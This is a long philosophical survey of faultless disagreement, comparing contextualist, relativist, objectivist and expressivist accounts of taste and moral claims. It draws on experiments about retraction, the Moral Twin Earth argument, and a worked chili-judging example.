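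The bubblegum experiments suggest that people can hear "Yumble isn't tasty" either as a report of their reaction or as a claim about the gum, and that a few extra words can shift them towards the first reading. This is roughly what hybrid relativists would expect. A contextualist such as Zakkou could instead say that some people judge what the speaker literally said, while others judge what she conveyed about whose standard is better. Dinges and Zakkou reply that such contextualists still have to show that something merely conveyed can affect judgements about "what I said" so strongly.

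### Whether anybody has to take it back

MacFarlane's argument depends on retraction being compulsory. If Yum may take back her praise of licorice but doesn't have to, her obligations are the same whether relativism or contextualism is correct. Marques (2018), in *Retractions*, argues that retraction doesn't support relativism, because people are not obliged to retract in the cases where MacFarlane says they are. In an earlier paper, Marques adapted an objection by Gareth Evans to argue that a speaker who asserts something need not commit herself to retracting it later and admitting that it was incorrect.

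Kneer found support for this in a case where the speaker had never liked the thing he praised. Participants firmly agreed that he had said something false, but they neither agreed nor disagreed that he had to take it back (4.25, close to the midpoint). Kneer concludes that no rule requires people to retract false assertions.

If he is right, his retraction question is weaker evidence about truth than it seemed. People who don't insist on retraction even for a claim they consider false might also call Yum's claim false without expecting her to retract it. The low retraction ratings are direct evidence against MacFarlane's retraction rule, but the case against his account of truth rests on the falsity ratings.

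In ordinary English, "required" suggests an authority that can impose a penalty. Kneer tested how much this matters with a case from an earlier experiment by Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin. Sally doesn't know where Joe is and says that he might be in Boston. Then George gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley. Kneer asked some of his 159 participants whether it would be *appropriate* for Sally to take back what she said, and others whether she was *required* to. The average rating was 5.75 for "appropriate", as high as he had expected from Knobe and Yalcin's result, but only 3.41 for "required".

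Marques (2024), in *Falsity and Retraction*, reran Knobe and Yalcin's experiment with native English speakers in North America, but asked whether retraction was required instead of whether it was appropriate. In a second experiment, she asked native Spanish speakers in Spain both questions. According to Kneer, the average response on whether retraction was required was about 3.2 for the English speakers and 2.9 for the Spanish speakers. These results concern "might" rather than "tasty", so they bear on taste only if MacFarlane is right that one retraction rule covers both.

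Knobe and Yalcin's participants thought it was appropriate for Sally to take back what she had said, even though they didn't think it was false. Knobe and Yalcin suggest that people often retract a remark to show that they no longer want others to rely on it. This fits Yum quite well, since she has a good reason to say "I take that back" if her friends keep bringing her licorice, even if she doesn't think she was wrong when she praised it. So even if MacFarlane is right about what he would say to his mother, that may not be evidence that the truth of his old remark has changed.

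Kneer has a more general argument against the rule. He describes a study of over 1,000 people in the United States, Germany and Japan, in which participants thought that a speaker should make a claim if she had good evidence for it, even if it was false. If assertions needn't be true, Kneer thinks it would be odd to require people to withdraw them for being untrue. The evidence on assertion is mixed, however. John Turri asked participants about Maria, who wrongly believes, because of an inventory, that she owns a certain Rolex. Most said that she should not tell a guest that she has one. Kneer and Marsili review this literature in *The truth about assertion and retraction* and conclude that an assertion must be true to be successful, but not to be permissible.

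MacFarlane could accept much of that and keep his retraction rule, because he separates permission to assert from the duty to retract, as in the case of Uncle Jack's lunch. The better evidence against the rule is that people don't judge retraction to be required when experimenters ask them directly.

A fairer test might avoid the word "required" and ask whether John, who now finds fish sticks disgusting, may still insist that he was right to call them delicious. Dinges and Zakkou tested something close to this with the reply "What I said was true. Still, Yumble isn't tasty", which people who had stopped liking the gum rated at 47 out of 100. Many people seem to hesitate to stand by an old claim, even if they wouldn't demand that anyone withdraw it.

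### What "right" and "true" can settle

Neither Kneer nor Dinges and Zakkou asked participants whether two people who disagree could both be right, though that question started the debate. The answers would be hard to interpret, because "right" is as ambiguous as "faultless". A participant who says that Yum and Yuk are both right may mean that each has honestly reported a reaction, that each has judged properly by their own standard, or only that neither deserves criticism. An experimenter would need follow-up questions to find out which, such as whether licorice is both tasty and not tasty. The participant would presumably say no, but that answer is consistent with every theory in the table.

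Counting how often people answer "No" doesn't help much either, because people sometimes say "No" to a statement that is true. Kneer discusses examples of this from the philosopher Justin Khoo. If somebody says that Jim ate some of the cookies, you can answer "No, he ate all of them", because you object to the suggestion that he left a few. In an exchange about licorice, Yuk might similarly be rejecting something Yum suggested, such as that Yuk would like it too.

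According to Kneer, the results of Khoo's experiments on "might" didn't fit any of the main theories well, although each theory could be adapted to fit them. In *Might do better*, Beddor and Egan present new results and defend a flexible relativism, on which the question people are discussing helps determine which point of view they judge from. The same idea might explain why participants answered so differently when the replies drew attention to their past reactions. But a theory that lets the point of view vary this freely is difficult to refute, and Kneer fears that relativists who keep making such amendments will end up with a theory on which anything goes.

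Kneer's participants mostly refused to call John's old claim false or to require him to withdraw it. MacFarlane therefore can't easily combine three claims: that "tasty" always works as he describes, that ordinary speakers use "true" for the content of a claim, and that they follow his retraction rule. Nonindexical contextualists don't need the rule, but they have the same problem with "false" unless people use that word to mean "inaccurate". Simple contextualists have to explain why "Yumble isn't tasty" and "I don't find Yumble tasty" led to such different answers in the same experiment.

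All these results about evaluative words come from examples about food and sandcastles. Judgements of beauty may follow a different pattern. Kneer accepts that what people like and what they call beautiful can differ if beauty is objective, whereas "The salad is delicious but I don't like it" sounds wrong to him. A visitor who has grown tired of a painting may still think it beautiful. To run the fish-stick experiment on paintings, Kneer would have to tell participants separately whether John had stopped liking the painting and whether he had stopped thinking it beautiful.

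## Whether the accounts carry over from taste to morality

Yum can let Yuk think what he likes about licorice. But if Alice says that it is wrong to make dogs fight for sport and Beth says that it isn't, Alice is unlikely to put this down to a difference in taste, and she may well call the police to stop a fight. Yet Kölbel included moral value among the subjects on which people might disagree without fault, and "wrong" does resemble "tasty" in some ways. People use both words to appraise things, and they can still disagree about how to apply them after agreeing about everything else.

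Lasersohn leaves the status of "good" and "beautiful" open. Philosophers who discuss those words usually want a theory of meaning that supports their ethical or aesthetic theory, and he thinks we should judge a theory of meaning by evidence about meaning, which is easier to do with chili. His evidence from the word "No" seems to carry over to morality, since Beth can naturally reply "No, it isn't wrong". This suggests she is denying what Alice said, but it doesn't show whether one standard makes Alice's claim true or false for everybody.

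### Wrong by whose code

People who extend contextualism or relativism to morality usually begin with disputes that nobody seems able to resolve. If honest, intelligent and well-informed people still disagree about right and wrong, perhaps each side is right by its own code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates one version of this idea with the sentence "It is wrong to sell people as slaves". On this version, the sentence is short for a longer one that names a moral code. The longer sentence is true if the code is that of the United Nations on human rights, and false if it is that of ancient Greece.

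Gilbert Harman proposed a more detailed version in 1975. As *The Way Things Go*, a recent defence of moral relativism, explains, Harman was concerned with what he called inner judgements, such as the judgement that somebody ought to do something. He gave them the form

Ought(A, D, C, M)

where A is the agent, D is an action, C is a set of considerations and M is a set of motivating attitudes. Suppose Alice tells her brother that he ought to give up his fighting dogs. She means that, given his concern for animals (M) and the fact that the dogs suffer (C), giving them up (D) is what the best reasons support. She can make this kind of judgement only if her brother shares the attitudes in M with her and, she assumes, with her audience. If he cares nothing for animals, she can still condemn him, but not by making an inner judgement.

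James Dreier's speaker relativism (1990) also makes the truth of a moral claim depend on a standard that the speaker's situation supplies. The view is attractive partly because it ties "wrong" to the speaker's own attitudes, which explains why people who call an act wrong are usually moved to avoid it. Harman and Dreier both called themselves relativists, but *The Way Things Go* classes them as contextualists because, on their views, the context of use supplies the standard.

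They therefore face the same problem contextualists had with chili. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument by the philosopher Jussi Suikkanen about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Utilitarians think pushing him is right, and Kantians think it is wrong. Both sides already accept that pushing him is right relative to utilitarianism and wrong relative to Kantianism. If that were all there was to being right or wrong, they would have nothing left to disagree about. Their disagreement is harder to explain away than one about chili, because the people involved have spent their careers studying both standards.

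A relativist in MacFarlane's sense can avoid the problem by keeping the standard out of the content. MacFarlane doesn't defend moral relativism. He applies his theory to "ought" only in its prudential sense, as in advice about what it would be sensible to do. *The Way Things Go* extends the theory to morality with a dispute about black pudding, which is made from blood. Alice thinks eating it is wrong and Beth disagrees. As with licorice, Alice should normally use her own standard to assess what Beth says.

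MacFarlane's retraction rule also looks more plausible for moral claims than it did for claims about the taste of fish sticks. A man who once defended dogfighting but now hates it would sound evasive if he said, "What I said was true, given my values at the time." We would expect him to take back his earlier claim, which contextualists have more trouble explaining than objectivists do.

### Demands on people with other values

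Moral claims seem to apply to people whether or not they share the speaker's values. If Ana stopped liking sardines, she would have no reason to keep buying them for herself. But if Alice stopped caring about dogs, we would not conclude that she could now go to dogfights without doing wrong. Alice herself would probably say that dogfighting would still be wrong even if she had grown up enjoying it.

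Relativists can explain that last remark. When Alice imagines having grown up differently, she still judges the dogfights in that imagined history to be wrong by the standard she has now. A contextualist can say much the same, provided that "wrong" refers to Alice's actual standard and not to whatever she would have approved of. Neither theory implies that approving of something makes it right.

The authority of Alice's standard over Beth is harder to explain. On Harman's account, Alice can't make an inner judgement about Beth if Beth lacks the relevant attitudes. A relativist Alice can truly say, by her own standard, that Beth ought to stop, but she can't claim that Beth has overlooked anything. Objectivists do claim this. They can add, as Enoch argues in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, that disagreement about right and wrong doesn't undermine the view that there are objective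 facts about it. Still, Beth may be no more willing to listen to an objectivist than to a relativist.

Moral disputes also need settling more often than disputes about taste. Ana can eat the sardines while Ben eats something else, but the law in Alice and Beth's town must either permit dogfights or forbid them. A law that leaves the choice to each woman's conscience won't satisfy Alice, because she is worried about Beth's dogs. Simon Blackburn describes a staircase of attitudes that fits this contrast. It starts with mere preferences, then rises to preferences we would like other people to share, and then to preferences we demand of others, so that we oppose anyone who lacks them. He thinks ethics begins around that last step.

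The need to act together doesn't prove that people already have a common standard. Ana and Ben needed a single cut-off for "spicy" chili, but they had to create one. This need also can't fully explain why morality seems different from taste, since people condemn slavery in ancient Greece even though they have nothing to arrange with the ancient Greeks.

Moral considerations can also overrule judgements of taste. Wright (2021), in *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value*, recalls the comedian Tommy Cooper, who had a fatal heart attack during a trick and slid down the stage curtain. Most of the audience laughed until they realised that he was ill. They had really been amused, but nobody who knew what was happening could go on saying that it was funny. It is much harder to think of a case in which the fun of an activity shows that it wasn't cruel. Wright doubts that moral considerations can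 overrule every word of taste, and he isn't sure that the way geese are treated to make foie gras can show that it isn't delicious.

### Moral Twin Earth

A well-known argument about moral disagreement started as an attack on naturalist moral realism. This form of objectivism holds that there are moral facts, which don't depend on anyone's attitudes and belong to the natural world that science studies. Its defenders need to explain how a word such as "right" comes to refer to a natural property, since nobody has found a convincing definition of it in natural terms. Richard Boyd answers by comparing "right" with "water". People used the word "water" long before they knew any chemistry, but it referred to H₂O because that was what they were responding to. Similarly, "right" might refer to whatever natural property causally regulates how people use the word, even if they argue for centuries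 about what that property is.

Hilary Putnam illustrated this view of "water" with Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ. Its inhabitants use "water" to refer to XYZ. If one of them says "Water is not H₂O", they aren't contradicting what we say about our lakes, and a chemist could clear up any confusion.

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a moral counterpart, called Moral Twin Earth, in the early 1990s. A dispute over the footbridge case illustrates their argument.

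1. On Earth, one natural property causally regulates the use of "right". Suppose it is the property of producing the most happiness.
2. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth also use a word "right" when they decide what to do and when they criticise one another. But a different property regulates their use of it, such as that of respecting certain duties.
3. According to the causal theory, a moral word refers to the property that regulates its use in the speaker's community.
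4. So "right" refers to one property on Earth and to another on Moral Twin Earth.
5. If an Earthling says that it is right to push the man and a Twin Earthling says that it isn't, both may be speaking truly, and neither denies what the other says.
6. Yet if they met, they would surely translate each other's word as "right" and argue about the footbridge, and they would seem to be disagreeing.
7. So the causal theory is wrong about moral words.

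The argument depends on the contrast between line 6 and the case of water. Travellers would stop arguing if they discovered that they had been talking about two liquids. But if they discovered that different properties regulated each side's use of "right", they would still have to decide what to do about the man on the footbridge.

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, conclude that these realists are relativists in spite of themselves. They call the resulting view chauvinistic, meaning that it ties the meaning of a word too closely to one group's use of it. (MacFarlane's charge of chauvinism was that objectivists must trust their own palates over other people's.) The other community in this paper is Martians, who would arrive at a duty-based theory after ideal reflection, while humans would arrive at one based on consequences.

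Horgan and Timmons suspect that such cases also occur on Earth. Putnam once described his disagreement with a colleague, the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought it morally impermissible for governments to spend money on welfare. Both men had thought hard about the implications of their views, and Horgan and Timmons doubt that more reflection would have led them to agree. If different properties regulated the two men's uses of "wrong", the causal theory would imply that they had been talking past each other.

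### What the argument threatens

Horgan and Timmons aim the argument at Boyd and at David Brink, who identifies moral properties by the role they play in human flourishing. They then consider Peter Railton's suggestion that a normative word refers to the property that fits its "job description", which is everything we expect the word to do. If the description of "right" includes a particular ethical theory, the word will mean something else to people with a different theory. If it includes only platitudes that everyone accepts, such as that right acts have something to do with human flourishing, too many properties will fit. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (Freiman 2014) says that the argument causes problems for several kinds of naturalist realism. Sean Holland has extended it to theories that compare moral properties to colours and explain them through people's responses. *Problems for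 moral twin earth arguments* replies that his extension works only against theories that connect moral properties to responses directly.

It is also a problem for contextualists such as Dreier, since people with different standards would again mean different things by "wrong". Relativists in MacFarlane's sense avoid the problem because, on their view, the Earthling and the Twin Earthling disagree about the same content. Expressivists avoid it too, since they can say that the two have conflicting attitudes towards pushing the man. Horgan and Timmons conclude that philosophers should give up on moral facts and explain moral language without them. An objectivist could instead keep moral facts and look for another explanation of how moral words refer to them.

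Defenders of naturalist realism have questioned line 6. David Merli, in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), argues that Horgan and Timmons describe their example too thinly, and that it loses its force once we fill in the details. Levy makes a similar complaint in *Moore on Twin Earth*. Merli also proposes a compromise, on which the travellers' moral judgements concern different properties but the travellers still disagree about what to do. An expressivist account then explains the final practical "ought" in that disagreement. David Copp has suggested a similar distinction. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, reply that Copp's efforts only show how serious the problem is. A realist could also deny that the travellers disagree at all, an option Rubin discusses in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*.

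Plunkett and Sundell accept that the travellers disagree, but suggest that the disagreement is a negotiation over how to use "right". Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, doubts that our reactions to the story are good evidence. Ordinary speakers know how to use their own words, but she sees no reason to trust their judgement about whether they would disagree with speakers of an imaginary language.

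Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* avoids these replies by leaving out the second speaker. In its example, you are an astronaut who wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. A nurse asks you about the footbridge, and you answer that it would be wrong to push the man. She then explains that you might have come from either of two almost identical planets. On D-Earth, treating people as ends in themselves regulates moral words, and everybody would agree with your answer. On C-Earth, total happiness regulates them, and everybody would push the man. Investigators find that your ship came from C-Earth, so the crash must have scrambled your moral judgement.

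According to the causal theory, you should now conclude that it is right to push the man. Sinhababu thinks the discovery wouldn't settle the matter for you. By contrast, if you learned that brain damage had scrambled your beliefs about chemistry and that XYZ regulated the word "water" on your home planet, you would accept that water is XYZ. Learning about the injury might reasonably make you less sure about the footbridge too. But you would be doubting whether you were thinking clearly, and you would try to resolve that doubt by thinking about the man and the five people, not by asking what your neighbours' word referred to. A utilitarian may find it easy to side with C-Earth, so Sinhababu also offers K-Earth, where killing strangers has the property that regulates "right".

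Sinhababu's other case is set on a planet like ours, where racism and sexism turn out to have the greatest influence, over the whole of history, on how people use "right". The causal theory would then imply that racism and sexism are right. Sinhababu says he would change his mind about water if he learned that XYZ regulated the word "water", but that no discovery of this kind would make him a racist.

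*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything about what is right in our sense and everything about what is right in theirs. Even if a realist could explain what each community's words refer to, she would still have to decide which of the two to consult when she acts. Knowing what the words mean doesn't settle that choice, and Ana and Ben were in the same position after they replaced "spicy" with "spicy-3" and "spicy-7".

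### Whether anything goes

Many people reject moral relativism because they think it would require them to tolerate atrocities. *The Way Things Go* quotes the philosopher W. T. Stace, who complained in 1937 that anyone who thinks all moral standards equally good will have to put up with slavery, torture and the burning of widows.

Stace's complaint combines two claims. The first is that every practice is permissible by some standard, which is hard to deny if we count every standard anybody could have. The second is that all these standards are equally good, which Paul Boghossian calls Equal Validity. MacFarlane's definition of relativism doesn't include the second claim. To call two moral standards equally good is to evaluate them, and Alice can only evaluate them by some standard. By her own, a standard that permits dogfighting is worse than one that forbids it.

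*The Way Things Go* argues that contextualists, by contrast, are committed to Equal Validity. Its example is female genital mutilation, which Alice condemns and Beth defends. A contextualist has to say that both women speak truly, and the paper concludes that Alice must suspend judgement. This doesn't follow. If "wrong" means "wrong by my standard" when Alice uses it, she can be certain that the practice is wrong, say so truly, and campaign against it. She can't say that Beth has said something false, which is a real drawback of contextualism.

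The paper's criticism of objectivists is also too harsh. It argues that they must either believe that their own standard is the objective one, which would make them infallible, or admit that they may be wrong, which would force them to suspend judgement. But someone who has counted 25 chairs can admit that she might have miscounted and still believe that there are 25. An objectivist can likewise condemn torture while allowing that some of her moral opinions are probably mistaken.

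Relativism is a claim about what makes moral statements true, and it doesn't tell anyone what to tolerate. "We ought to tolerate other people's customs" is itself a moral statement, so a relativist will accept it only if her own standard supports it. An objectivist may believe that eating black pudding is wrong for everyone and also that nobody should be stopped from eating it. A relativist may believe that the truth of "Dogfighting is wrong" depends on who is assessing it, and still want the police to arrest people who stage dogfights. The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks relativism makes intolerance psychologically harder to keep up, because a relativist knows that other people may be right by their own standards. This may be true of many relativists, but it is a prediction about their psychology.

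Beth might object that Alice is only imposing her own standard. Alice can agree that she is judging by her own standard, since she has no other. But if Beth asks why dogfighting is wrong, Alice will talk about torn ears and broken legs. She counts the dogs' suffering as a reason because of her standard, but she wants Beth to care about the suffering itself.

This also shows that a dispute about cruelty can be faultless only in a limited sense. By Kölbel's principle (TR), Beth makes no mistake if dogfighting really is permissible in her own perspective. If it is, Alice can grant that (TR) permits Beth's belief and still blame her for having that perspective. Anna could regard Marco's palate as equal to hers after their argument about sushi, but Alice can't regard Beth's values as equal to hers while she condemns them. Alice and Beth's dispute therefore lacks the parity that Wright looked for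 in disputes of taste.

### What a moral claim could be true of

A relativist who condemns dogfighting says it is true by her standard that dogfighting is wrong. The philosopher Daan Evers asks what could make such a claim true. Wright replies with examples from taste but presents the problem as one for relativism about value in general.

On the relativist's account, the content of "Dogfighting is wrong" doesn't include anybody's standard, so it seems to describe a plain fact about dogfighting, of the sort some objectivists believe in. But relativists don't think such facts exist apart from people and their standards. The fact would have to appear when Alice assesses the claim and disappear when Beth does, though it isn't about either of them. Prinz complains that a property of this kind would "wax and wane". Wright thinks the problem is more serious, since Alice and Beth may assess the claim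 at the same moment, and the world would then have to make it both true and false.

One way out is to say that Alice and Beth might live in different worlds of value, which contain the same dogs but differ in what is wrong. Wright compares this with Aristotle's view of the future, on which the facts themselves change with time, so that a prediction of a sea battle isn't yet true the day before and becomes true when the ships engage. Carol Rovane defends a relativism of many worlds. Her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, is that deferring to one's parents is obligatory within a traditional Indian way of life but not within an American individualist one. She thinks that nobody can embrace both truths, but she accepts that they don't contradict each other. Wright compares such people to two speakers, one of whom says that it is raining in Edinburgh and the other that it isn't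 raining in Timbuktu. So this version of relativism gives up the disagreement that relativists set out to explain.

A relativist who wants to keep a single world has to say what "Dogfighting is wrong" represents. It can't represent the injuries, the betting and the other facts that Alice and Beth agree on, because these don't settle whether the claim is true. It also can't represent the fact that dogfighting is wrong by Alice's standard, because Beth accepts that too. Wright concludes that if truth depends on the assessor, evaluative claims don't represent facts.

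Wright considers a reply based on pictures. An outline of a hand with the thumb on the right correctly shows a left hand seen from the back, or a right hand seen from the palm. The same drawing can therefore be accurate or inaccurate depending on the point of view, and perhaps moral claims represent things in the same way. Wright answers that the point of view helps determine the drawing's content, or what it tells us about the hand. If you know only that an outline like this accurately shows a glove, you can't tell which hand the glove fits. A contextualist would expect content to depend on point of view, whereas relativists say that truth varies even when the content stays the same.

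Relativists can answer Evers by accepting that evaluative claims don't represent facts, since they then don't have to give an account of the facts. But this again raises Wright's question about pâté, which was why they still need relative truth. Wright thinks people become moral relativists because they find it hard to believe in moral facts that are independent of us, and they can reject such facts just by denying that moral claims represent anything. They could then use "true" merely to endorse what somebody has said.

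Wright may be dismissing relative truth too quickly, because relativists can easily use it to explain why arguments like the one about the Burgundy are valid. Any standard that makes both premises true also makes the conclusion true. Wright would rather explain evaluative claims by how people use them, but he would then have to show how that explanation extends to claims containing "if" and "not", as Gibbard tried to do for expressivism.

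Wright also works out his alternative only for simple matters of taste and leaves moral value for another occasion. One of his examples suggests why morality might need a different treatment. John calls a roller coaster at Coney Island terrific fun, notices his friends' grey faces, and retreats to "Well, I am enjoying it, anyway". Wright's explanation is that we call things fun partly to find pleasures we can share. The only opponent of slavery in a town of slave owners has no such reason to retreat to "Well, I disapprove of it, anyway". If people use "wrong" to make demands on those who don't yet share their attitudes, as Blackburn's staircase suggests, her neighbours' disagreement gives her more reason to keep calling slavery wrong.

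## Telling a mistake from a difference of standards

Before Alice decides how to answer Beth about dogfighting, she needs to know why they disagree. Beth may believe that the dogs hardly feel their injuries, which a vet could correct. But a vet can't help if Beth knows exactly how much the dogs suffer and gives it less weight than Alice does. The same question arises when people disagree about food, where the lower stakes make it easier to work out what counts as a mistake and what as a different standard.

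### When disagreement is a sign of error

Suppose Ana says that the mushrooms by the path are safe to eat and Ben says that they aren't. Both assume that one of them is wrong, so Ben mentions the white gills, and Ana remembers that the species she had in mind has brown ones. Huw Price thinks people would lose exchanges like this if they didn't treat disagreement as a sign of error. As Kölbel reports the argument, Price imagines a community whose members make only what he calls merely opinionated assertions and have no rule that asserting something untrue is a mistake. He thinks they would soon adopt the rule, because arguing helps people pool what they know.

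Kölbel thinks the most sensible system of communication would apply this rule to only some subjects. A teacher corrects a child who miscounts the chairs, but will usually let a child call chocolate ice cream delicious even if the teacher can't stand it. This is how children learn which contents are discretionary.

People can make mistakes even about discretionary contents. Bob, for example, has forgotten Mai Zetterling's face and needs a photograph. Kölbel's other example is a learner who claims to believe that chocolate ice cream is delicious but denies wanting to eat it, even in normal conditions, such as when she isn't full. Kölbel thinks people will criticise her for not having mastered the word "delicious", or perhaps for not knowing what chocolate ice cream is. A photograph won't help her, because she hasn't yet understood what sort of opinion she is claiming to have.

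Dugas objects that Kölbel's relativism is at odds with the social and epistemic function of disagreement. The objection has some force, because people who disagree about food seldom know at the start whether their tastes differ or one of them has made a mistake. If they treated every such disagreement as harmless, Bob would never look at the photograph. But Kölbel can accept this, since two people can take a disagreement about taste as a reason to check for ordinary errors and stop once they have ruled those out. They can't stop there with the mushrooms, because if they still disagree, at least one of them must have missed something.

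Other philosophers have looked for the difference between such subjects in truth itself. In *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, Wright (2021) gives up his earlier claim that intuitionistic logic can make sense of faultless disagreement, and relies instead on alethic pluralism, the view that being true may amount to different things in different subjects. Price disagrees with him even about the subjects to which Wright gives the more substantial kind of truth. Price is an expressivist about truth itself, and thinks people use the concept to express approval or disapproval of one another's assertions. *Truth's dialectical role* (2024) proposes instead that they use it to acknowledge, or refuse to acknowledge, a speaker's authority. This idea is useful for taste, because Yuk can decline to rely on Yum's word about sweets without thinking she has made a mistake, whereas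 Ben can hardly decline to rely on Ana's word about mushrooms without thinking she might be wrong.

### Why tasting matters

Suppose a critic you trust writes that fried rattlesnake tastes just like fried chicken, and you love fried chicken. MacFarlane points out that it would still be odd for you to say "Fried rattlesnake is tasty" if you had never tried any. Arguably you know how rattlesnake tastes, and you have good evidence that you would like it, so the problem isn't simply a lack of evidence. He concludes that people may call a food tasty only if they know its flavour first-hand. He thinks all words of aesthetic appraisal seem to carry a similar requirement.

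Tasting a food doesn't always entitle someone to judge whether it is tasty. The berry *Synsepalum dulcificum* makes lemons taste sweet, so somebody who has just eaten the berry isn't entitled to call lemons tasty. Similarly, a person who has a cold or has just brushed her teeth isn't entitled to call a food not tasty. According to MacFarlane, this is because people in these conditions don't find out how the food itself tastes.

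Later in his book, MacFarlane observes that it is easy to have tastes and much harder to describe them, which may help to explain why the experience has to be one's own. Ana can tell whether she likes a chili by eating it, but if asked what standard she was using, she would probably just list chilis she likes and dislikes. So she usually can't judge a chili from a description, whereas she could tell from a suitcase's measurements whether it is too big for an aeroplane. The comparison with chicken is a rare case in which a description might be enough, and even then people prefer to say "I'd probably like it" or "It's supposed to be tasty". As long as speakers keep to this habit, hearers can infer from a plain "It's tasty" that the speaker has tried the food.

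The habit may not be universal. Davies describes a context in which speakers depart from MacFarlane's rule for "tasty" and "not tasty", and argues that MacFarlane's case against objectivism about "not tasty" fails there. That case depends on people trusting their own palates, so it is weaker wherever they judge by something else.

### What pressure to agree is good for

MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, asks what people would lose if they had no words like "delicious" and "funny" and could say only that a food tasted good to them or a joke amused them. They would have fewer arguments, since a report of one's own tastes gives others little to contradict. MacFarlane suggests that such words may exist partly to provoke these arguments. When he contradicts someone who has called skiing fun, he hopes to change what she enjoys so that they end up judging by the same standard,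 even though he doesn't think her claim is false by the standard she already has.

MacFarlane thinks this works because people find controversy uncomfortable, which gives them a motive to bring their attitudes together. The discomfort may be a brute fact of psychology, or it may have an evolutionary explanation, as Gibbard suggests. Under MacFarlane's rules for the argument, you may challenge an assertion if you have good grounds for thinking it inaccurate by your own standard, and the speaker can answer by showing that it is accurate by hers. You can therefore both follow the rules and keep arguing without agreeing until somebody's standard changes or, as he puts it, "the game gets boring".

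MacFarlane says that people's reasons for wanting a shared standard vary by subject. They want others to appreciate their jokes and to tell them jokes they like, and they obviously benefit from sharing information. He gives no reason for wanting a shared standard for food, and the case there seems weaker. A family that cooks one dinner a night has a reason to bring its tastes together, unlike strangers who order separately.

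Art raises the same difficulty. In *De Gustibus*, Kivy (2015) asks why people argue about works of art when they aren't trying to get anyone to act. *Disputing Taste* mentions one possible answer, that people use these arguments to align with peers who share their preferences. It also says that a theory of such arguments has to explain why they revolve around objects, go on at length while people offer and withdraw reasons, and help to form and regulate aesthetic practices. Discomfort might explain why two concert-goers want their argument to end, but not why one of them replays the slow movement and asks the other to listen to the cellos.

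In the last chapter of *Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane defends relativism on different grounds. His main example is "knows", and he compares two computers that record who knows what. A contextualist computer has to store, with each entry, the standard in force at the time. A relativist computer applies only the current standard and deletes every entry that fails it. This saves memory, just as a card player saves memory by keeping a running total instead of every round's score. MacFarlane thinks the point is particularly compelling for taste, because people have so few ways of describing a past standard. If Yum keeps a list of tasty sweets, she can cross off licorice when she stops liking it. She doesn't need to record that it was tasty by last year's tastes, because she uses the list only to decide what to buy now.

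This gives Yum a reason to take back her old claims, but no reason to press Yuk to change his. It also assumes that nobody will need the old standard again. If a cook complains that last year's chili contest was unfair, the organisers need to know which criteria the jurors used, and a list of the verdicts the jurors still agree with won't help.

Andy Egan has a more restrictive account of when it makes sense to press somebody to agree. He thinks people should stop making claims of taste once they know that their tastes differ. He holds that to think something is funny is to attribute to yourself a disposition to respond to it in a certain way. When you say that it is funny, you invite your hearers to attribute the same disposition to themselves. The invitation is appropriate only if they are like you in the relevant respect, or if everyone assumes that they are.

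When two people have similar dispositions, an argument about a joke may show that one of them is wrong about her own disposition, perhaps because she heard the joke in a bad mood. But if their dispositions differ, a hearer who gives in may come to believe something false about herself. Egan thinks that such people can still disagree, but that something is wrong with their exchange. If his account were extended from jokes to food, it would explain why Anna and Marco had more reason to discuss their sushi than Yum and Yuk have to discuss licorice.

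### Two jurors and one bowl of chili

Jurors have a stronger reason than most people to compare their verdicts, since they have to award a prize. Suppose that Ana and Ben score each chili out of 10. Ben gives one bowl 8 and calls it good, while Ana gives it 4 and says that it isn't. Ben's marks were 10 for flavour and 2 for heat, and he counts flavour for three quarters of the score:

- Ben: (¾ × 10) + (¼ × 2) = 8

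Ana might have arrived at 4 in any of these ways:

1. She had false information. She agrees with Ben's marks and uses his criteria, and both of them halve the score of any dish that contains ready-made sauce. Somebody told her that this one did, but the cook had made the sauce herself.
2. She didn't taste the chili. She was running late and guessed 4 from its pale colour. If she had tried it, she would have given it 8.
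3. She misapplied her own criteria. She gave the chili 10 for flavour and 2 for heat, and meant to count flavour for three quarters, but she swapped the weights by accident: (¼ × 10) + (¾ × 2) = 4.
4. She holds other criteria. The contest has no published criteria, and Ana thinks heat is what matters most in a chili. She gave the same marks and counted heat for three quarters on purpose, which again makes 4.
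5. She ignored the contest's published criteria. Under the rules she accepted when she agreed to serve, flavour counts for three quarters. She preferred her own weights and used them anyway, with the same result.

Nobody could tell from Ana's score sheet alone whether she had made a mistake. The sheet would look the same whether she swapped the weights by accident, thought the swapped weights were better, or swapped them knowing that this broke the rules.

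The table shows what a defender of each view can say about her. It uses the simple form of contextualism, in which "good" normally means good by the speaker's criteria.

| Why Ana gave 4 | Objectivist | Contextualist | Relativist | Expressivist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | She is wrong about the sauce, and the one true standard decides whether she is wrong about the chili too | Her verdict is false, because the chili is good by her criteria | Her verdict is untrue by her own standard, so she has made a mistake | Her disapproval depends on a false belief |
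| No tasting | She lacks proper grounds, even if her verdict happens to be true | She lacks proper grounds, and her verdict is false by her criteria | She lacks proper grounds, and her verdict is untrue by her own standard | She is expressing an attitude that she hasn't properly formed |
| Misapplied criteria | She reasoned badly, whatever the true standard is | Her verdict is false by her criteria | Her verdict is untrue by her own standard | Her verdict conflicts with the criteria she accepts |
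| Other criteria | Either she or Ben is wrong about the chili | Both can be right, each by their own criteria | Neither has broken a rule of belief, though each must call the other's verdict false | Their attitudes conflict, but neither need have made a mistake |
| Published criteria ignored | She broke the rules, even if she is right about the chili | She broke the rules, and her verdict is false if "good" here means good by the contest's criteria | She broke the rules, and her verdict is untrue by the contest's standard, though it may be true by hers | She went against a rule that she had agreed to follow |

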